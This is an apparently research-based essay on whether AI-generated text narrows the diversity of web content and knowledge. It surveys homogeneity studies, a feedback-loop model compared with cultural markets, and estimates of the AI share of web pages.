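*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared LLMs' answers to standard creativity tests with people's answers. According to the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the LLMs' answers were substantially more similar to one another than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for differences in the answers' structure. This comparison is better evidence of narrowness than a high similarity score alone, though creativity tests are a small and unusual sample of what people write.

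It is less clear whether models are growing more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found a significant fall in variety across three years of model releases. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the trend depended on the method. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The evidence that each model repeats itself more is stronger than the evidence that all models are converging, so a web written by several models may retain variety that a web written by one would lose.

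### Fewer facts than a web search

Texts can resemble each other and still contain different facts, so *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counts claims. The researchers gave 27 models 200 kinds of request about each of 155 topics, then used another LLM to split the answers into about 70 million individual claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. To make the comparison fair, they reduced larger samples until each covered about the same fraction of the claims its source could produce.

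The most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. The top 40 Google results for the same topics had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search results was less complete than the models' samples. Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones, perhaps because larger models memorise more text and repeat it.

But variety increased over time in every model family except Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline. Giving models search results also increased variety substantially. The comparison with web search favours search in one respect, because the web pages had many authors while each model was measured alone. Several models together might cover more than any one of them. The researchers also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles about eight countries. For five countries, the claims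 reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones, and for none did they reflect the local-language articles significantly more. Models may therefore leave out locally documented knowledge even when they produce many different claims.

### What happens to people's own writing

Much AI text begins with a person's draft or opinion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the essay took a neutral position 69% more often than the people without a chatbot. They were just as satisfied with the result, but rated it less creative and much less in their own voice. When the researchers plotted the essays' embeddings, this group's essays formed a tight cluster.

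The other 28 people with access either used the chatbot little or used it mainly for information and advice, and their essays resembled those of the control group. This suggests that how people use an LLM matters more than whether they have access to one. But participants chose how heavily to rely on the chatbot, so random assignment does not rule out other explanations. For example, people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the chatbot write.

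A second test avoided this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after feedback from an expert. Three LLMs revised the same drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the LLMs' revisions changed it more and in a common direction. The LLMs removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns when asked for a general revision, and still removed 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits.

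On the researchers' plot, the LLM revisions occupied an area that contained no human essay. The plot shows only two of the embedding's hundreds of dimensions, so the area may not be as empty as it looks. But word counts support the finding that LLMs changed the essays more than students did. A measure of how far word frequencies moved from the original draft was mostly 0.2 to 0.3 for students and had a mean of 0.48 for Claude Haiku, the LLM that changed the meaning least. The word "averaged" is therefore misleading in another way, because the edited essays became more alike by moving away from human writing rather than towards its centre.

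### A hundred rounds without retraining

Small shifts in the same direction can add up if models repeatedly process one another's output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a prompt, a second model describe the picture, and the generator draw a new one from the description. After 100 rounds, runs that began with very different prompts had converged on about a dozen stock motifs, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors.

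Neither model learned anything during the experiment, so retraining could not have caused the convergence. A caption omits most of a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with likely details. The loop is far more closed than the web, where few texts pass through a hundred models without anyone adding a new detail. Because the loop also used pictures as well as text, the experiment shows how far sharpening can go without retraining but can't predict its extent in ordinary writing.

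### News that became more varied

AI rewriting can also make a collection of texts more varied. In *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) took all 104,761 digital news articles published in Denmark in 2022 and replaced 10% to 50% of them with LLM rewrites of other outlets' reports on the same event. They then measured the embedding similarity of articles about each event.

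Danish outlets rely heavily on one news agency, so their articles were already very similar before AI rewriting, with an average similarity of 0.79. Rewriting made this coverage more varied with all three LLMs tested. When the researchers excluded articles that used agency text, the average similarity before rewriting was 0.70. Among the remaining articles, rewriting a single source made coverage more uniform, while combining two sources made it less uniform.

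An invented example shows how narrow output can increase variety. Suppose ten human articles have a similarity of 0.79 to one another, and an LLM replaces five of them. The five new articles also have a similarity of 0.79 to one another, but only 0.70 to the remaining human ones. There are 20 pairs within the two groups and 25 pairs across them, so the average similarity falls to (20 × 0.79 + 25 × 0.70) / 45 = 0.74 because the set now mixes two styles. If the LLM replaces the other five too, only one style is left and the average returns to 0.79.

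The LLM articles did have narrower ranges of length and several other features than the human articles. They also dropped many more names and numbers from their sources than they added. Coverage could therefore become more varied, as measured by embedding similarity, while losing facts, the kind of loss that matters most for the tail. The prompts asked for articles that differed from their sources in language, tone and themes, so a publisher that only asked for a rewrite might get less variety.

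### Getting the variety back

Prompts can restore some of the variety that models lose by default. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas of different models still overlapped and leaned heavily towards digital technology. In the climate study, asking a model to brainstorm first recovered some of the lost topics, and a model specialised in climate questions recovered more.

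Training can also help, but it can weaken a model's other abilities. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to match how often people give each answer in a word game. One question asked for something people read besides books. Of 100 people, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Before training, the model failed to produce any of the human answers for about 30% of such questions. Afterwards, it failed for about 20% of questions it had not seen in training. On political survey questions, training also brought the model's answers closer to the human distribution than a single change of temperature did. Changing the temperature can flatten a distribution, but it cannot fix the order in which the model ranks the answers. However, Jo found that the model trained on the word game lost creative ability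 in other tasks.

A higher variety score does not always mean better text. Mahapatra trained small models with a penalty for confident predictions, and the proportion of distinct four-token sequences in their output rose from 0.28 to 0.80. But perplexity also rose, from 48 to 787, so much of the new variety was probably noise.

### Which kinds of narrowness are well supported

The best-supported finding is that one model's answers to the same request are more alike than their shared subject would explain. There is also good evidence that post-training narrows the topics models bring up, and that a single model offers fewer distinct claims than a web search. Heavy editing by LLMs pushes different people's essays in a common direction, though the evidence for this comes mainly from essays about one subject. Evidence is mixed on whether models from different companies are becoming more alike.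 The evidence contradicts the idea that AI text is an average of human text.

None of these results gives the sharpening rate for the web. Most of the experiments deliberately exclude variety in requests by repeating the same one many times, whereas people who publish AI text ask about different subjects and often supply their own notes. If a thousand shops each ask a chatbot to describe their own products, the descriptions may share a structure and a few favourite phrases but will still contain a thousand sets of facts. The results would differ much less if a thousand people asked the same chatbot for a general article on saving money. The narrowing that reaches the web therefore depends on how much users contribute as well as on the models.

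## Which parts of the comparison hold and which fail

Recommenders and LLMs both add their output to the data their successors learn from, so one equation can describe both loops. Some market findings depend only on this shared structure, while others depend on particular facts about songs, shoppers and shops.

### One equation for both loops

Suppose there are two ways of expressing an idea, and one is less common. Let s be the less common form's share of the text that today's models learn from, and let h be its share in independent human writing. If AI text makes up a fraction a of new text, the form's share in the next round is

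s′ = (1 − a)h + a·T(s)

where T(s) is the form's share in what the models write. A convenient choice is

T(s) = s^γ / (s^γ + (1 − s)^γ)

If γ = 1, models reproduce the shares they learned. If γ is above 1, they use the more common form more often than their training text does, and if it is below 1, they use it less often. When a model chooses between two whole expressions, γ is 1 divided by the temperature, so γ = 1.5 is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.67.

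This is the equation of the two-urn model with new labels.

| Two-urn model | Web loop |
|---|---|
| p, the share of customers who would buy white without advice | h, the form's share in independent human writing |
| r, the chance that a customer accepts the recommendation | a, the AI share of new text |
| g(X), the chance that the shop recommends white | T(s), the form's share in AI text |

The equation is an illustration that nobody has fitted to the web. It assumes that each model learns only from the latest round of text. If models learned from everything published so far and *a* stayed the same, the share would approach the same value more slowly.

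This example uses h = 0.10 and a = 0.35 and starts with purely human text. With γ = 1.5, the form's share falls from 10% to 7.8% in the first round and 7.3% in the second, then settles near 7.2%. The last row below uses the urn model's rule, under which the recommender always picks the leader.

| How models treat the less common form | Long-run share |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | 0.143 |
| γ = 1 | 0.100 |
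| γ = 1.5 | 0.072 |
| Threshold rule: never use it while it is behind | 0.065 |

Most of the evidence on chatbots points to a γ above 1, and developers have a reason to keep it there. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports that sampling from a sharpened version of a base model's probabilities recovers many of the gains in mathematics, coding and question answering that usually require further training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, produce more varied text than the text they should match.

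Recommenders can sharpen too. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows that a recommender built on the transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, can turn a small difference in popularity into a disproportionate difference in exposure, which corresponds to a γ above 1. If users follow the suggestions and the platform retrains on the resulting records, the least popular items can disappear first.

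Human writing keeps the form's share from falling below (1 − a)h. With a = 0.35, a form can lose at most 35% of its original share, however strongly models sharpen. Rare forms come closest to that limit. With γ = 1.5, a form that makes up 10% of human usage loses about 28% of its share, while one that makes up 0.1% loses about 34%.

Rival long-run outcomes, like the two possible winners in the urn model, can arise only if aγ is greater than 1. For γ above 1, the curve T(s) is steepest at s = ½, where its slope is γ. If two webs start with different values of s, the gap between them in the next round is at most aγ times as large. When aγ is below 1, the gap shrinks toward zero and both webs reach the same share. With a = 0.35, rival outcomes would require γ above 2.86. With γ = 1.5, they would require AI text to make up more than two thirds of new text. If AI text made up 90% at that same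 γ, and human writers used both forms equally, one form would end with a share of about 93%.

If a = 1, the floor disappears. With γ = 1.5, a form that starts at 10% falls to 3.6%, then 0.7%, then 0.06% over three rounds. Any γ above 1 eventually eliminates the minority form in this case.

In the urn market, the first few sales can decide the winner, but the web loop starts with a vast stock of human writing in which one form is usually well ahead. Early accidents probably matter more for new things, such as the name of a recent invention, because little older text mentions them.

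### Copying a count and copying a text

A music service's feedback loop acts on play counts, so plays can become more concentrated without any change in the songs. In the web loop, a phrase or opinion becomes more common because more pages contain it. Since s is a share of text, not visits, retraining alone gives no reason to expect attention to concentrate. Search engines and recommenders might still concentrate attention, as they can with pages that people wrote.

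A song's play count rises only when somebody plays it, but a crawler may save a page that nobody has read. AI text can therefore change a corpus simply because it is cheap to produce. Music Lab's participants still judged a song for themselves before downloading it, whereas an unread page is not screened unless a developer filters the corpus.

A page also combines thousands of choices about wording, facts and emphasis. Someone who publishes a chatbot's article for its useful facts also publishes its phrasing, so wording can spread without anyone choosing it.

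### Separate worlds and one shared web

In Music Lab, early luck helped different songs in different worlds. Sharpening doesn't depend on early luck because it favours whichever form is already most common, and models trained on much the same human writing will often favour the same form.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in ordinary chat with their answers in JSON, a format that other programs can read. JSON narrowed the answers, usually by giving a larger share to the answer that was already most common in chat. This happened in 28 of 31 categories. The other three had weak favourites in chat. Among insects, for instance, ant led with 43% in chat, but butterfly led with 60% in JSON.

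Developers' training methods can also push different models in the same direction. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found that the people who rate answers for preference training systematically favour familiar text. Any developer who relies on such ratings is likely to reward familiar answers, although these shared pressures don't make the models identical.

### Scarce attention and lasting text

Listeners can't spend the same hour on two artists, so a hit can take listeners away from other songs. A text collection, however, can grow without losing pages. If 1,000 pages describe a village custom and people publish a million AI pages that never mention it, the custom's share of the text falls, but all 1,000 pages still exist. The equation tracks only shares, so it can overstate the loss for a model that learns from a complete archive. It describes the loss better if developers train on a sample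 of fixed size.

An archive protects readers less well than it protects models, because readers have limited attention. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, therefore defines collapse to include a narrowing of what people think is available and useful. Information that everyone considers too much trouble to look up has no practical use, even if a copy survives. An archive also contains nothing about events after its pages were written, so the supply of new human writing matters even if nobody deletes the old.

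### Writers who gain by being different

The urn model has no producers, whereas publishers on the web can change what they write, and many lose readers if their pages resemble everyone else's. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this incentive.

In the model, several producers use the same AI tool to make one item each. Each type of item has a value that reflects demand. A producer earns the full value of a type if no one else makes it and less if others do, for instance because they split the value equally. Raghavan assumes that the tool ranks the types from most to least likely, and that producers can use prompts and settings to make the probabilities more or less even, in effect choosing their own γ, but cannot change the order.

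Suppose two producers choose between a type worth 3 and a type worth 2. A producer without competition would always make the first. If both make it, they earn 1.5 each, and either could earn 2 by switching. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy. If each makes the first type with probability p, both types must then bring the same expected income:

3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2)

In equilibrium, each producer makes the first type with probability p = 4/5 and expects to earn 1.8, but p = 3/5 would serve the market best. The expected value of the demand that at least one producer meets is 3.0 if both always make the first type, 3.6 in equilibrium and 3.8 when p = 3/5.

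Raghavan proved general versions of these results. In equilibrium, output becomes more diverse or stays equally diverse as more producers enter or as the penalty for making the same thing as others increases. It is never more diverse than the socially best output, but it always achieves at least half the maximum social value.

However, competition does not make all types equally common. When very many producers split the value equally, output follows demand, so the two types would have shares of 60% and 40%. An idea that interests few readers would stay rare.

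Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, such as a fish beginning with S. Under the usual rules, an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. In the main simulations, players who gave the same valid answer split the point. Up to 15 simulated players used one of six small open LLMs and could change only its temperature. Raghavan drew 2,000 answers for each of 25 combinations of letter and category at every temperature, and a seventh LLM judged whether each answer was valid.

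As the number of players grew, the equilibrium temperature rose, though it did not exceed the socially best one. Llama 3.1 was the better LLM for a single player, with 92% valid answers against 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, those who used Phi-3.5 scored higher, and when players could choose between the two, most chose Phi-3.5. At high temperatures, much of Llama 3.1's extra variety came from wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 produced a wider range of correct ones. Competition among users could therefore give developers a reason to offer models with more varied output.

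A further test measured content similarity directly. Simulated producers chose among four image generators to make app icons from written descriptions, and the icon closest to the real one won. When there were more producers, their choices spread over more generators and the icons looked less alike.

Raghavan also tested whether changing the prompt changes how an LLM ranks answers. Across 11 prompts, including some that asked for answers nobody else would think of, rankings varied much less within each LLM than between LLMs. Different LLMs may therefore rank the same answer first but order the rest differently. Publishers benefit from those differences only if they use different LLMs.

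The experiment has practical limits. It counted "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which overstates variety. Some combinations of LLM and number of players had no equilibrium of the kind Raghavan studied. Raghavan also calculated what strategic players would do rather than observing people.

A larger question is how much of the web resembles the game. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have no reason to avoid problems similar to other teachers' until solutions to those appear online for students to copy. Shops probably have no reason to avoid similar returns policies either, since customers want a policy to be clear rather than original. Some cultural markets even reward similarity, as in Adler's theory of stardom, but Raghavan's model excludes such benefits.

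Developers who collect public web pages for training data benefit from the pages' diversity, but the writers receive none of that benefit and may not know that anyone has collected their work. Raghavan warns that writers may therefore produce far more uniform text than would be best for society. Competition for readers protects the variety that readers reward, which may not include the rare facts and phrasings that a later model needs.

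Chatbots that credit their sources could change publishers' incentives. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers who write documents to earn attribution in AI-generated answers. Only a narrow family of the attribution rules it considers guarantees that publishers' strategies stabilize. How publishers adapt may therefore depend heavily on the platform's rule.

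### When rare knowledge costs more

In Raghavan's model, every type is equally easy to produce, and producers know what each is worth. In Peterson's simulation, rare knowledge is harder to obtain, and people have to learn its value from experience.

1. Peterson represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas near the centre and rare ones in the tails.
2. In each round, 25 people choose between a random draw from the whole curve at full price, a cheaper AI draw from the centre, and doing nothing. AI draws lie within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean. On a normal curve, this would exclude about 45% of the total.
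3. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the 100 most recent draws. People earn more if their draw moves this curve closer to the true one, and they use past rewards to estimate what each kind of draw is worth.
4. Every ten rounds, a new generation treats the current range of public knowledge as the full range.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI draws, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson reports that the 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. (The rounded distances give a ratio of about 2.4. For the 50% discount they give 4.4, although the paper states 3.2.)

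People in this simulation have a reason to seek rare knowledge, because it offers larger rewards when neglected. But many keep buying the cheaper AI draws if they are slow to notice those rewards. The damage was smaller when people learned faster from recent results, and fast learning could offset a larger discount. The damage was minimal when AI draws extended to two standard deviations from the mean.

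The progressive decline depends on the assumption about generations. Without it, public knowledge loses part of its tails and then stabilises. Peterson suggests that a "generation" could mean people who grow up with a narrower view of what there is to know, or AI systems that summarise one another's summaries.

The sharp limit on AI draws is probably too pessimistic. Peterson asked several chatbots which philosophers and traditions had addressed human well-being. Asking for "diverse" philosophers made little difference, but asking about one region at a time, from a list of 34, raised the evenness of the combined answers from 0.55 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means every name is equally common. People who know where to look can get some rare knowledge from a chatbot, but those who don't know it exists may never ask.

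Raghavan and Peterson both assume that people can gain by supplying what others neglect, but they reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about costs and information. A specialist magazine that can see which articles attract subscribers is probably closer to Raghavan's producers. A site that earns a tiny amount from each of a million generated pages has little reason to pay for research, so it is closer to the people in Peterson's simulation who buy the discounted draws.

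### Human creators and free AI content

Cheap AI content could also drive human writers out of the market, which would raise a and lower the floor. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a contest for attention in which an AI system's strength depends on human work. If people produce an amount x on a topic, the AI system produces αx^β, where β is between 0 and 1. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium when AI acts as a separate competitor.

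In this model, an AI system that displaces human creators also reduces its own output, but its output may fall more slowly than theirs. If β = 0.5, cutting human output to a quarter only halves the AI system's output, so the AI share of the total rises. Uniqueness alone therefore does not rule out an equilibrium in which AI content dominates. The model also assumes that AI systems learn nothing from AI content, so it leaves out the feedback loop that matters for the forecast.

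Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, also predicts coexistence, by analogy with financial markets. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit from research, but without research, prices could not reflect new information. Similarly, if AI supplied all the content people wanted, nobody would pay for human work, and AI systems would have only stale information to learn from. This suggests that some human writing will survive, especially about new events, but it does not show how much or how varied it will be.

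Variety can fall even if no creator leaves. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators who work by hand as bearing a cost and making something that matches their own taste. Creators who use AI bear no cost and get a random draw from the AI system's output, whatever their taste. Each switch to AI replaces one person's independent choice with another sample from a shared source. Real users can steer a chatbot with their own notes and instructions, so the model best describes those who steer it least.

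AI developers who need human work could pay for it. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models a platform that buys human content knowing that AI can use it to generate more, including content on other subjects. Writers would then get a share of the benefit that Raghavan describes, but only if developers buy their material instead of collecting it for free.

### Whether human writing stays independent

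The equation treats human usage, h, as fixed, but people who read AI text may begin to write like it. If human usage of the less common form moves halfway from its original level towards that form's current share of web text, the form settles at about 5.5% instead of 7.2% (with a = 0.35 and γ = 1.5). That is below the 6.5% floor, which holds only if human usage stays fixed.

People may also contribute less to shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people who work on their own problems also add to a shared stock of general knowledge. Good AI advice reduces the need for this work. Each person benefits at first, but the shared stock receives fewer contributions. As it shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, so people contribute even less. If effort responds strongly enough to rewards, the community can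 end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none. More accurate AI advice makes the loss of all general knowledge more likely and, beyond some level of accuracy, inevitable.

Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of their model, says public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow fell by 25%. It objects that the prediction of collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to rewards, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. In an extension of the original model, AI-generated data do add some general knowledge, and some general knowledge then remains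 after a collapse.

Fewer contributions to a site don't necessarily make it less varied. If people now take routine questions to chatbots and post only unusual ones, rare material could make up a larger share of the site.

The speed of retraining may also affect how much independent information survives. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled people who each receive one piece of private information, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI system that keeps learning from people's beliefs. A system that updates quickly learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced, and no range of rules for weighting people's beliefs then reliably makes the community better informed than it would be without AI. Such a range exists if updating is slow enough. Local systems that specialise in different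 topics also improve learning, while replacing them with one global system worsens it for at least one topic.

Everyone in this model eventually reaches the same belief, even without AI, so the model measures accuracy rather than variety. It is still relevant to h because it shows that text from many people can contain little independent information if they all learned from the same system.

### What carries over

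| Prediction or assumption from cultural markets | Does it transfer to the web loop? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strengthens what is already common | Yes, if models sharpen | The same equation describes both loops, but with γ = 1 the shares do not change |
| Independent choices limit the loss | Yes, while human writing stays independent | The floor is (1 − a)h, and it falls if people imitate AI text or write less |
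| Early accidents decide the winner | Mostly no | Human writing already favours one form, and rival outcomes require aγ above 1; new subjects may be exceptions |
| Separate populations develop different favourites | Only weakly | Models share sources and often sharpen in the same direction, though they differ in their less common answers |
| Attention concentrates on a few items | Not through retraining | Retraining copies text rather than visits; search engines and recommenders may still concentrate attention |
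| The items themselves stay the same | No | Models write new text, so content can become more alike |
| Neglected items remain available | Partly | Old pages can survive in archives, but readers may not look for them and they cannot cover new events |
| Producers do not respond | No | Competition rewards difference where readers value it, while cheap AI content discourages costly research |

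## Checking the forecast against the web

The AI share of new text determines how far the web loop can shrink a rare form. Published estimates of the AI share of web text range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they count different things. All are far below the forecast in a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

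### New pages and all pages

To study new pages, Dolezal and colleagues sampled those that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, first saved in a given month. By mid-2025, a detector classified about 35% of them as AI text. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found a higher share among new articles in Common Crawl. That share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 48% after two years, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

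Other researchers sampled from all the pages in Common Crawl at a given time, regardless of age. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI text on 10% of English pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 23.6% for pages in all languages in August 2026. A fifth study, *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026), counted whole sites and found that AI text made up most of the prose on 20.9% of those that first appeared in its sample in early 2026.

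| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, in any language | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| He and colleagues | New sites that are mostly AI text | Early 2026 | 20.9% |
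| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |

The two figures for new pages differ partly because Graphite counted only articles and lists, which companies often publish to attract visitors from search engines. The sampling methods also differed. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a site with 20,000 posts counted no more than a site with 20, whereas in Graphite's random sample of pages the larger site had a thousand times as many chances to appear. Some mostly-AI sites have thousands of posts. *DeGenTWeb* describes a group of 18 that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them.

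The AI share is higher among new pages than among all pages largely because the total includes pages written before ChatGPT. Suppose a web has 1,000 pages from before ChatGPT and gains 100 pages a year, half of them AI text. The AI share of new pages is 50% every year, but the AI share of all pages is only 4.5% after one year and 14% after four. The Pew figures show the same pattern, with an AI share of 35% among newer pages and 10% overall. If the dated pages were typical and older pages contained no AI text, those figures would mean that about 29% of all pages dated from after ChatGPT's launch. This estimate is rough because, as Pew Research Center notes in its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset.

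A flat share of new articles is therefore compatible with a rising share of all pages, but it doesn't explain why the rise has accelerated. In the example, the yearly gain shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 2.7 by the fourth year. Visokay and colleagues found that the yearly gain grew, from 4.6 points between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points since.

One possible reason is that older sites are switching to AI text and publishing faster. He and colleagues examined 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only 1% of sites met the same test. In a separate sample of sites from search results, older sites that are now mostly AI text had a median of 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's launch as before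 it. For other older sites, the median was 0.7. Pages that Graphite leaves out, such as descriptions of products and services, may also be catching up with articles.

### One archive, two answers

The two studies that disagree most used the same archive and the same free detector, Open Pangram, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, more than three times Pew's figure for English pages.

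Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other repeated material, then kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of the archive's pages. A page with little besides a menu or a login form has hardly any text that AI could have written, so leaving such pages out raises the AI share. The Pew researchers kept them and gave the detector each page's full body text.

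Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a fraction θ of pages contains AI text, the detector catches a fraction s of those pages, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the human pages, then the share it flags is sθ + f(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

θ = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the Pew samples, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. On a benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used, it detected 72% of AI text. Correcting for these rates changes a flagged share of 10% to a true share of 12.7%. The correction matters, but it is much too small to explain the whole gap.

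Visokay and colleagues calculated that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if nobody extracted the main text first. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

Their own estimate is also less certain than its 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. They measured the detector's false-alarm rate on pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. A rise in flagged pages since then could mean more AI text or more false alarms. The main model assumes that the detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of the model with this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A pilot that let the false-alarm rate change gradually gave estimates from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. A second detector, Binoculars, could have helped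 distinguish an increase in AI text from an increase in false alarms, but in the fitted model it was barely better than chance on ordinary web pages.

Detectors can also miss AI text, especially from new models. In September 2026, He and colleagues generated 67 sites with a commercial AI website builder, and their Binoculars-based system missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all 67 of the builder's sites but would have cost more than 300 times as much to run on the full sample. The researchers therefore treat their 20.9% figure as a lower bound.

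Part of the uncertainty comes from how AI text is defined. When people wrote essays and scientific texts with an LLM, the detector Open Pangram flagged 94% of the results as AI text, while Binoculars flagged 34%. No single figure can be correct until researchers decide how much LLM help makes a person's writing count as AI text.

### Far from the centre

Visokay and colleagues also compared different parts of the web by PageRank, which measures how central a domain (a registered name such as wikimedia.org) is in the network of links. A domain's PageRank is the share of time that a surfer who keeps clicking links at random would spend there in the long run. If domain A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A, the surfer spends 40% of the time on A, 20% on B and 40% on C. A has only one incoming link and C has two, but A scores just as high because its link comes from a domain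 that the surfer visits often. The full calculation adds occasional jumps to random domains so that the surfer cannot get stuck.

In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the most central domains contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The most central tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least central tiers contain 99% of all domains, including those of a dog-walking service, a hair salon and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

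The two lowest tiers supplied 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of the pages. With the mix of pages across tiers held constant, the AI share rose by 24 percentage points in these tiers and by 16 points in the others.

AI text has grown fastest on pages that few other pages link to. This is nearly the reverse of a superstar market, where a hit song gains listeners because people already pay attention to it.

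A surfer who follows links meets somewhat less AI text than a crawler that saves every page. The top tier has about 4% of eligible pages but 30% of their PageRank, averaged over all the years in the study. Even if AI text made up 27.5% of pages on every domain outside the two most central tiers, as it does in the least central tier, the surfer would meet it on only about 21% of visits, compared with 23.6% of pages for the crawler.

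Low PageRank may partly reflect a domain's age, because new domains have had little time to attract links. The pattern held when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and domain ending, but they did not adjust for domain age.

Links are also only a rough guide to what people read. In 2025, He and colleagues sent 10,000 how-to questions to the search engine Bing, and for 43.8% of them at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly-AI site. Bing ranked such sites almost as high as others, with a median rank of 12 against 11. Graphite, by contrast, reports that AI articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. None of these studies measured whether visits or links became more concentrated over time, so they do not test the claim that attention gathers on fewer sources as AI text spreads.

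The owners of mostly-AI sites usually have a commercial motive. In Common Crawl, He and colleagues found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of these sites, compared with 59.9% of others. Only 2.3% used tools for building a regular audience, such as newsletters, compared with 7.1% of others. Mostly-AI sites seem to earn money from single visits, so their owners have little reason to pay for distinctive research. These sites were also about twice as likely to share an advertising account with another site, so fewer people may be behind this text than one would expect from the number of sites.

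AI text is unevenly spread across domain endings too. The two studies that compared domain endings found different levels of AI text but ranked the endings in nearly the same order.

| Domain ending | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The difference between languages is less certain. Visokay and colleagues estimated a share of 17.0% for pages with no English, about half the share for pages only in English. But the detector caught only 36% of the AI text in other languages on the available benchmark. That benchmark covers few of those languages and uses text from models of about 2023. Different versions of their model gave estimates of 13% to 18%. AI text was more common in English in every version, but the size of the gap depends on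 the assumptions.

### Thirty-three monthly samples

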